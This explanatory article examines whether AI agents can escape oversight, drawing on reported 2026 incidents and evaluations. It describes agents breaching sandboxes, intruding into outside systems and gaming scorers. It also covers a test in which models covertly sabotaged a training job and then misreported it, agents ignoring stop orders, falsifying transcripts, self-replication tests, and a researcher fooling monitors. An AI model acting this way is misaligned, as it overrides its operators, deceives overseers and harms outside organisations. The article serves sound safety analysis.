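# Could AI agents on the open web escape human oversight, and what evidence would settle it?

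## What it would mean for an agent to escape oversight

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act as well as answer. A chatbot answers a question about ferry times with a written reply, whereas an agent can open the ferry company's website, read the timetable and, given a payment card, buy the ticket. The operator is the company or person who runs the agent and can stop it.

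During 2026, several AI developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), disclosed that agents in training or testing had acted on real websites and servers without permission. Press coverage used similar language for very different events. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* described agents that "swarm and escape" their test environments, after a case in which agents had broken through technical barriers. Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* used the heading "Meta's Muse goes rogue" for a case in which someone had set up a test incorrectly and left it connected to the internet. "Escape" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an agent turns text into changes on a website.

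### From the model's output to a website

A language model only produces text. To turn that text into action, the operator wraps the model in a program, usually called a harness, that sends it instructions and a list of tools, reads its output and carries out any correctly formatted request. Suppose a tour company asks its agent for the price of a ferry crossing on 3 May. The model first writes out its reasoning, or "chain of thought". Then it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here the browser) and an address to open. The harness can store the reasoning, tool calls and results from a run in a record called the transcript.

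The harness is also the earliest point where anyone can step in. A monitor, which is software or a person that checks an agent's activity and raises alerts, can read the tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built after its summer incidents. When it detects unexpected internet access or an aggressive attempt to probe or leave a test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a monitor can keep its own log of the time and reason for each alert.

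If nothing blocks the call, it goes to the sandbox, a computing environment that should limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model outputs. In the ferry example, a browser starts up on one of these machines. The sandbox can log which programs ran and which files changed. That log matters most when a single tool call launches a script that performs a hundred actions, because the transcript then contains the script and its printed output but not necessarily each action.

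Next, the browser's request has to leave the sandbox through its outbound access, meaning the network connections to the outside that the sandbox allows. Traffic commonly passes through a gateway, a machine that checks each destination and forwards or refuses the request. The gateway's log usually holds times, destinations and amounts of data, but it often lacks the text that the agent typed into a form, because most web traffic is encrypted. Some sandboxes have no general route to the web but can reach one particular service. At OpenAI this was an internal package service that models could install software from, and it had its own internet connection for downloading that software. In the weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, agents found ways to make that service send requests for them. A website contacted this way receives the connection from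 the service, so the operator needs the service's own log to tie the visit to an agent.

Last, the ferry company's server receives the request. An ordinary server log records the time, the page, a network address and the browser's description of itself. The address belongs to the operator's gateway or cloud provider, which may serve thousands of other customers, and the entry may not identify the model or the run. If the agent submits a form, the site also adds a row to its database. The server then sends the page back along the same path, the harness adds it to the model's input, and the model writes its next step.

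An agent can go from one step to the next without a person taking part. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic analysed in September, models alternated between reasoning and tool calls without any human turn, and each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Seeing, tracing and stopping

Oversight means that responsible people can see what an agent does, trace it to its operator and stop it. Any one of these abilities can fail while the others remain.

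On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October. They then found the submission in their own tip records, marked as spam. They had held it for more than two months without any reason to connect it with an AI developer. Tracing can also fail after someone has noticed an act. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found crude and apparently failed hacking attempts by agents against Library and Archives Canada. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but, as Ortutay reports, the lab did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company.

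Stopping an agent is technically the simplest of the three, at least while the model runs on machines that the operator or the developer controls. With a consumer product, the user can usually end the task and the developer can usually cut off the model. But someone has to know there is a reason to do so. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not recognize the significance of what the agents were doing. The company began stopping the runs on 19 July, after a security alert. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff could not have stopped them sooner. Under the company's newer rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

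### Five claims

An **out-of-scope action** is one that the task or the operator did not permit, whether or not a technical barrier stood in the way. For example, the tour company's agent is asked only for a price but buys the ticket with the company's stored card. It bypasses no technical barrier, because it was allowed to use the web and visit the site, and the payment page worked normally.

A more serious case of this kind occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

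It is not always clear what an agent is allowed to do. The Philadelphia model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not forbid filling in and sending a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still classes sensitive form submissions as things Claude should not have done. That is surely right about a made-up murder tip. But where nobody wrote the limit down, deciding whether an action was out of scope means judging what the operator would have refused, and people can disagree about that. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The statement "You do not have internet access" does not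 set a limit, because it only describes the test and may be wrong.

**Boundary breach** means getting past a technical barrier, such as a sandbox's network limits. If the tour company's gateway allows access only to the ferry site, and the agent uses a flaw in the gateway to open a newspaper's site, that is a breach even if the visit is harmless. A breach can also be in scope, because an operator may ask for one. For example, Anthropic advises testers to have a model try to break out of its sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.

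It also matters whose barriers an agent broke through. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, so they did not have to break anything to leave the test. They then got into the systems of three outside organisations by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents broke through both the test's own barriers and those of outsiders. The remedies differ because checking the configuration before each test would have closed Anthropic's open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents used flaws in the package service that nobody had known about.

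**Unobserved action** is action that nobody responsible notices when it happens, though records may reveal it later. Much of what agents do is unobserved and harmless. No one at the tour company watches the agent read forty timetables overnight, for example. It becomes worrying in combination with the first two claims. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but mostly it ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. In a July review, it found intrusions going back to April, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not detected them either.

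An **unrecoverable action** is one that no surviving record can reveal. If the tour company deletes transcripts and gateway logs after 30 days and the ferry company deletes its server logs after 14, then on day 31 nobody can establish from records whether the agent opened the page on cancellation terms. This is true even if the agent was allowed to open the page, or a clerk watched it do so. Losing one record often isn't enough to make an act unrecoverable. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, the rebuild wiped a message board that agents had improvised there, but the company's timeline still dates the first entry to 12 May and quotes the agent's reasoning from that moment. Nobody can produce a confirmed example for this fourth claim, because confirming one would require a record. The most anyone can show is that the records which would have revealed such an act no longer exist,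 or never did.

**Loss of the power to stop** means that the agent keeps running somewhere its operator cannot shut it down. Getting into another company's servers does not amount to this, though people sometimes infer that it does. The agent sends commands to those servers, but the model that generates the commands still runs where it ran before, so they stop when the operator ends the run. To keep going, the agent would need a copy of the model's weights (the large files of numbers that make up the model) on hardware outside the operator's control, or access to another model that the operator cannot cut off. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's three July cases.

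Programs that an agent leaves behind can do damage after its run ends, but they cannot work out new steps without a model. In one of those cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. Ending Claude's run would not have taken it down.

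People can also lose the power to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose an employee installs the ferry-price agent on a rented server, then leaves the company with the only password. The agent keeps checking prices within its scope and sandbox, and someone at the company still reads a log of its every step but can't stop it.

### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

One good record is enough to prove that an agent did something, provided it is authentic, dated and links the act to a particular run, or at least to an operator. The Philadelphia case meets that standard because Anthropic's account of the run matches the entry in the police's tip records, and losing other logs would not change the conclusion. The Canadian evidence shows that someone's agents probed the site but does not establish whose they were.

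Proving that an agent did *not* do something is different because it requires complete records of every run and every route out, and a search that can recognise the act in whatever form it took. Suppose a hotel asks the tour company to confirm that its agent never touched the hotel's booking system. The company knows of 1,000 runs and has transcripts for 990, none of which mentions the hotel. The agent could have contacted the system in one of the ten runs without transcripts, or in a run the company has forgotten about. It could also have done so in one of the 990, if a script contacted the hotel without printing the fact, or if the agent used a numerical address and the company searched for the hotel's name.

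Narrower denials are easier to support. If all traffic in March went through one gateway, and the gateway's log for that month is intact, the log alone can support the statement that no agent connected directly to the hotel in March. That statement is useful, but the hotel asked for one saying that no agent had ever done so.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, the company found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The three original findings still held, but they had not shown that there were only three incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This is far stronger evidence that no other such cases occurred, but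 it covers only transcripts that the company had stored and included in the search.

Outside investigators face the same limit with less time. Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it all, including one that had taken part in the intrusion, and could not confirm that this agent was honest with them. Axios reports that their work dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs as early as May. The review established a good deal about that week but could not rule out much about the weeks before it.

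### The main disclosures of 2026

The list below gives the dates when the acts were disclosed, often weeks or months after they occurred. It is not a count of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report of 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Dates without a named source come from Ortutay's timeline or from the companies' reports discussed above.

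- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out that intrusion during a test.
- **30 July:** Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests.
- **4 August:** The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet.
- **5 August:** Meta disclosed that one of its models had got online during a test and hacked another company.
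- **5 August:** OpenAI reported incidents in outside testers' evaluations; in one, as Willison (2026) noted, a model exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs.
- **5 September:** OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to a public wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*.
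- **9 September:** Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, from January.
- **16 September:** Six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.
- **18 September:** Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test.
- **24 September:** Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June.
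- **25 September:** OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways.
- **28 September:** Transluce reported the attempts on Library and Archives Canada to the Canadian government.
- **9 October:** Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other unintended actions, some on US government websites.
- **23 October:** Anthropic published its assessment of the UK tests.
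- **23 October:** OpenAI said it would end internet access for frontier models in training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported; OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline replacement.

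## Arguments about why agents might escape and what would stop them

When the agents in the 2026 disclosures went outside their limits, most were working on an assigned task. Researchers had two reasons to expect this, one based on how developers train models and the other on what almost any goal requires. These reasons support different claims about escape, and the usual objections are stronger against one than the other.

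### Training that rewards finishing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a scorer scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. The scorer often checks only the result, so an attempt that reaches it by breaking the rules earns the same reward as one that follows them, unless the scorer detects the violation.

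Training favours a forbidden route over the permitted one when f × (1 − d) is larger than h, where h is the chance of passing by the permitted route, f is the chance that the forbidden route works, and d is the chance that the scorer detects it and gives no marks. For example, in an ordinary task where h is 0.9, f is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the forbidden route passes 40% of the time, so training favours the permitted one. If the task is broken and h is zero, training favours the same forbidden route, and would favour even a much less reliable one. Stricter checking raises d, which makes cheating less rewarding but gives the agent more to gain from hiding what it did, because concealment lowers d again.

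80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, describes a case that fits. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged the instruction and noted that the scorer tested only outputs. It then found a free model elsewhere online and used that instead. Wiblin adds that cheating reaches very high rates only on very hard or impossible tasks, which matches the arithmetic.

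This argument gives good reason to expect out-of-scope action, and also boundary breach wherever a barrier stands between the agent and a passing score. It gives reason to expect unobserved and unrecoverable action mainly where being seen would lower the score. It gives little reason to expect people to lose the power to stop an agent, since nothing that happens after a run is scored can raise the score. The exception is a run with a cap on computing power, where getting more would help the agent finish. Wiblin regards this as the main reason a model in mid-2026 might set up unapproved agents.

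### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) bases its argument on an agent's goals instead of its training. Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources at other people's expense, because all of these help it win more games. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the general claim, now known as instrumental convergence, that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to keep running, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources. Having a goal here means selecting actions by their expected effect on some outcome, which need not involve feelings.

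If the claim holds for real agents, it supports all five kinds of escape, and of the two arguments, only this one bears directly on loss of the power to stop. Its strength depends on the task. The tour company's agent gains almost nothing by continuing to run after it has found today's ferry price, but if it is told to keep a price list correct for a year by whatever means it chooses, it has some reason to avoid interruption. Even then, resisting has to offer a better chance of success than complying, and an operator who notices resistance will probably end the run at once. The argument therefore gets stronger as developers set longer tasks and as agents get better at avoiding notice.

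The evidence so far is limited. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, points to one agent that took computing power to mine cryptocurrency and another that ignored commands to stop. The first agent seems to have been gathering resources. The second case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that ignores a typed command usually still stops when someone shuts down the program running it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

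The July intrusion at Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A drive towards self-preservation should have produced the opposite behaviour. The agents may have adopted the group's success as their working goal, in which case the sacrifices served it. But a theory that fits both outcomes predicts little until someone can establish which goal an agent has. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to test for resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't let us estimate how often agents will resist.

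### Agents that only want to pass

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, takes nearly the opposite view in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), saying the agents were committing cybercrimes "on their own initiative". Both descriptions fit the July case. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it for the sake of the test they were taking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

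These agents pursued a passing score, not their assigned task, which was to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. The difference would matter to the tour company, which wants the correct ferry price rather than a figure that will get past whoever checks it.

The narrow motive hardly makes the conduct less worrying for the owner of a website that an agent breaks into, because the stolen data and the repair bill are the same. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) gives the example of the Morris worm of 1988, a small self-copying program that had no wish to be free but infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Katie Moussouris's security firm, Luta Security, likewise attributes the danger to capability combined with "relentless, misdirected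 optimization".

The motive helps predict where trouble will occur, which gives developers something to fix. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat in July had usually received tasks that had been made impossible by mistake. Removing such tasks from tests would remove much of the incentive to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, is more concerned that training tasks may have similar flaws, which would teach models that honest work fails and hacking succeeds. If so, fixing only the tests would leave the habit of hacking in place.

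Motive matters far more to whether people lose the power to stop an agent. An agent that wants only to pass its task has no reason to keep a server running into next month. One that valued its own continuation would have reason to prepare for escape on every task, even easy ones, and to behave well whenever it expected to be watched. That the agents of July 2026 wanted only to pass their tasks is therefore evidence against a lasting escape by them. This evidence will weaken as tasks get longer, because an agent told to run a shop for a year needs to keep running to do its job.

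### What lasting independence requires

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, rates loss of control on a scale from 0 to 5. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. Much of what separates these incidents from Level 5 is practical. An agent needs a model and hardware outside its operator's control, a way to pay for them, and a way to survive being discovered.

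The model is the hardest thing for an escaping agent to get if it needs a copy of its own weights. Wiblin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. As of May, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Paid access to a model over the internet is easier to get, but the provider can close the account. The agent could also use a model whose weights anyone may download, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the intrusion. Switching to such a model might make the agent less capable, but no AI company could then cut it off.

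Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and whoever owns the hardware can see the load and the bill. So far, agents seem to have difficulty earning money honestly. In one trial that Wiblin cites, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs. Agents could also steal what they need. In July the agents found login details that people had left exposed online and used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. Running a large model would take far more computing power than that, and the owner of that much hardware would probably notice the theft.

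Unlike the escape itself, survival is a problem that never ends. The agent has to keep its access working and its copies in contact for weeks without leaving a cloud log entry or an invoice that prompts someone to investigate. One mistake may be enough to expose it, even if the people hunting for it have made many.

An agent must meet all of these requirements at once, which is a strong argument against lasting independence today. But meeting most of them depends on ability, which has been rising quickly. The requirements also don't affect the other four claims, since an agent can do a great deal of harm in an afternoon using its operator's own account. Inside an AI company, most of them are already met, because the weights are loaded and the company pays for the hardware.

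### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR examined that last possibility in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In the terms used here, METR found that agents could plausibly act out of scope and unobserved, but could not take away the companies' power to stop them.

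Most of the evidence about agents' motives came from cases where they cheated on tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Agents were uneven in the skills they might use to escape. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were markedly worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

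To study opportunity, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could read his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately, and current models have to do that kind of thinking in text that a monitor can read. Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that the company would catch a hostile Claude within days, or weeks at most.

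A sceptic can reasonably reply to METR's report that cheating is weak evidence of a motive to start a rogue deployment. A model that disables the stopwatch in a speed test has shown that it will tamper with a test, but it is a large step to infer that it would also set up covert servers. METR's conclusion, which it qualifies with "plausibly", depends on that inference.

The reassuring half of the report depends heavily on people being able to read models' reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since warned that this reasoning is quickly becoming less readable, according to the newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*. Developers could accidentally speed this up by penalising models for suspicious thoughts, which would train them to leave those thoughts out. Alexander quotes Beth Barnes of METR, who credits OpenAI with refusing to do this.

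Another weakness is that METR's conclusion depends on somebody actively investigating. At OpenAI, weeks passed between the first warning signs and that kind of effort, although the company had started those agents' runs itself, so they were not quite a rogue deployment as METR defines it.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra helped lead the Frontier Risk Report and was then one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI. In a personal essay in late August, she listed five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected a few separate breakouts but found about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, some 700 of which joined the attack. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled but found several working message boards. She had assumed the agents were after the answers, but most of the effort went into fooling the scorer. She was also surprised by how ready the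 agents were to give up their own chances for the group, and by how much work they put into falsifying their own transcripts.

Cotra thinks that leading agents will probably be *able* to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She argues that another jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness as large as the last one could motivate them to try. She then describes a path she calls plausible, in which the deployment weakens the company's monitoring, draws in newer models and gains control as staff hand over more work. The six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up the deployment, though some readers took it as a prediction of an AI takeover.

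She also judged that the incident went more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. This is the weakest part of the essay, because nobody has a way to measure that distance. The July agents far exceeded earlier ones in number, coordination and concealment, but they made no comparable progress towards having their own model, hardware and income. A takeover from within a company might not need these, however.

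Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, suspects that some of the models involved had received no alignment training (the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend). If so, the incident provides little evidence about whether such training works. Alexander notes that this is a guess, and that OpenAI has confirmed only that the filters that normally block hacking requests were absent. Shlegeris adds that alignment training might not have prevented the attack, since released models cheat too. His objection weakens the case that the agents companies sell would behave like these. It matters less for Cotra's forecast, which concerns what happens inside AI companies, where unreleased models with fewer safeguards are common.

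The economist Tyler Cowen was reassured by how little harm the intrusion did. Alexander replies that a mild first cough is no reason to relax about a cancer diagnosis. His analogy assumes that the condition will get worse, which is part of their disagreement. Still, the small damage is evidence only of what these agents did with their access. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said the case may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get", partly because later agents may hide better.

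### Whether ordinary security is enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can control AI with methods already used in other fields. An agent should have only the access its task needs, a rule called least privilege. Circuit breakers should halt it when it crosses a set threshold, and its changes should be reversible where possible. They also call for defences outside the model, in the systems it might attack, and expect these to work against a misbehaving agent much as they do against a human criminal.

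Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to instrumental convergence. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that researchers could find out.

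The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Much of the worst conduct was discovered in testing, before the models had been given important responsibilities. But the argument assumes that failing a test is harmless to everyone else, and these tests were connected to real systems. It also assumes that the owners notice promptly. The essay's expectation that agents trained to maximise a single score over long periods would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" now looks less plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) return to the subject at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which offers what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

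Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will search hard for whatever holes remain. She wants developers to change what models are motivated to do, under enforced common rules. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better AI also helps defenders, who have the advantage of being able to examine the system they are defending against.

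What happened in July can't settle this argument, because the defences that failed were not strong. According to Luta Security, a single vulnerable package service separated the models from the internet. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" but the models had become more powerful. If he is right, ordinary precautions were too weak for these agents, but stricter ones might still contain them.

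The strictest way to contain an agent during tests and training is to give it no outside connection, and OpenAI has said it will train its frontier models that way. But an agent that books ferries cannot work offline. Its operator can restrict it to a few sites, cap its spending and require approval for purchases, though each limit makes it less useful. The case that agents on the open web are secure therefore depends on how much usefulness operators will give up and whether agents respect the limits operators keep.

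## Controlled tests of whether agents stay within their limits

Forecasts like Cotra's combine guesses about what agents will be able to do and what they will try to do. Researchers test the two separately. To measure ability, they tell an agent to do the forbidden thing and count how often it succeeds. To measure inclination, they give it a different task with an opportunity to overstep and see whether it does. For the tour company's agent, researchers testing ability might tell it to get a ferry ticket without paying. To test inclination, they would ask it only for the ticket's price, but leave the company's card details in a file it can open.

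The chance that a run ends in an escape is the chance that the agent tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that tries once in 10,000 runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts will escape about 80 times in a million runs. A high score for ability is therefore weak evidence about risk until someone has measured how often the agent tries. Even if attempts are rare, a company that launches millions of runs may still see escapes.

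### Whether an agent can copy itself

Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of a model on another machine, is the ability that bears most directly on whether people could lose the power to stop an agent. AISI's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, splits it into 20 families of small tasks, which cover getting money and computing power, obtaining model weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping access. The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, where a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. AISI warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or that it would try to.

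*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out all the steps of self-replication in sequence, which RepliBench did not. The prompt instructed each agent to break into a server and install a complete, working copy of a model there. Claude and GPT agents cannot reach their own weights, so they had to copy the open-weight model Qwen3.5 instead. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs (33%), or 15% of all runs when its 46 refusals are included.

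A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate trial, a single prompt started the model on one machine, and each copy attacked the next target until the model was running on four machines across three continents. That took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the prompt named the server to attack. The target also needed enough graphics memory to run a large model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication on the real internet is probably finding machines that have this much memory and a weakness an agent could exploit. They did not test whether an agent could find them.

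*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a longer test of a self-copying program built around an open-weight model. In fifteen seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the program copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to hide the program, so the trials do not show that it could spread unnoticed. Because they also built it to spread, its success is not evidence of what an ordinary agent would choose to do.

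The newest result, from October, concerns much cheaper hardware, such as off-brand TV boxes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models at Anthropic. Small models completed many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

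Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The second objection matters more, because the operator can still stop an agent whose model runs elsewhere. It does not apply to the Qwen trials, where each new copy ran on the machine it had taken over.

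In about 18 months, agents have gone from passing separate steps to completing the whole chain, though only against targets that researchers had made easy. There is much less evidence that agents would copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. They also report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025, although measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. But a person can tell an agent to copy itself, and experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents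 acting alone.

### Agents that object to the job

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in simulated workplaces were inclined to overstep their limits. This Anthropic-led work follows 2025 tests in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. In the new case studies, agents covertly change code, help with fraud, mislabel transcripts to influence later decisions, and coach people to disclose confidential information.

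In the sabotage scenario, the agent works for an AI company that plans to train away part of a model's ability to report on its own inner states. According to the agent's records, it objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead overruled it and then restricted its right to post. Twelve models each went through the scenario 20 times, and another AI model sorted the 240 transcripts by outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run it arranged for the training to have no effect, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but several often blocked or altered the work and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

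Both kinds of interference are out of scope, but only the covert kind undermines people's ability to see what an agent does. A team that knows its agent has put a hold on a job can lift the hold or use another agent.

GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways in different runs of the fraud scenario. In one, it helped a company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself, although it later refused to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In another, it reported the founder to the company's lawyer and then, after he had told it to stop taking actions, warned the investors while he was away. For the operator, this is a failure to obey an order to stop, even if many people would sympathise with the warning. An agent that had misread the accounts could do the same to an honest founder.

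These results show that the behaviour occurs repeatedly, but not how often it occurs in real workplaces. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different scenario might have produced failures in the models that did well here. Twenty clean runs are also weak evidence that a model does not commit sabotage, because a model that did so in one run in seven would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record.

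### Replaying an incident with the evidence changed

Simulated workplaces cannot explain why agents attacked real organisations in 2026. The Claude models involved may have made an honest mistake, because their instructions said they had no internet access. In September Anthropic tested this explanation on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI. In its reasoning, the model had repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

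The researchers cut the transcript off at two points, one while the model was still exploring and one just before it committed to the package. They edited the most recent results to make the surroundings look more clearly real or fake, then let the model continue. At the second point, signs that the surroundings were real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. In one replay it said that the site looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

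The model avoided uploading the package by its original route only when it was explicitly told that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

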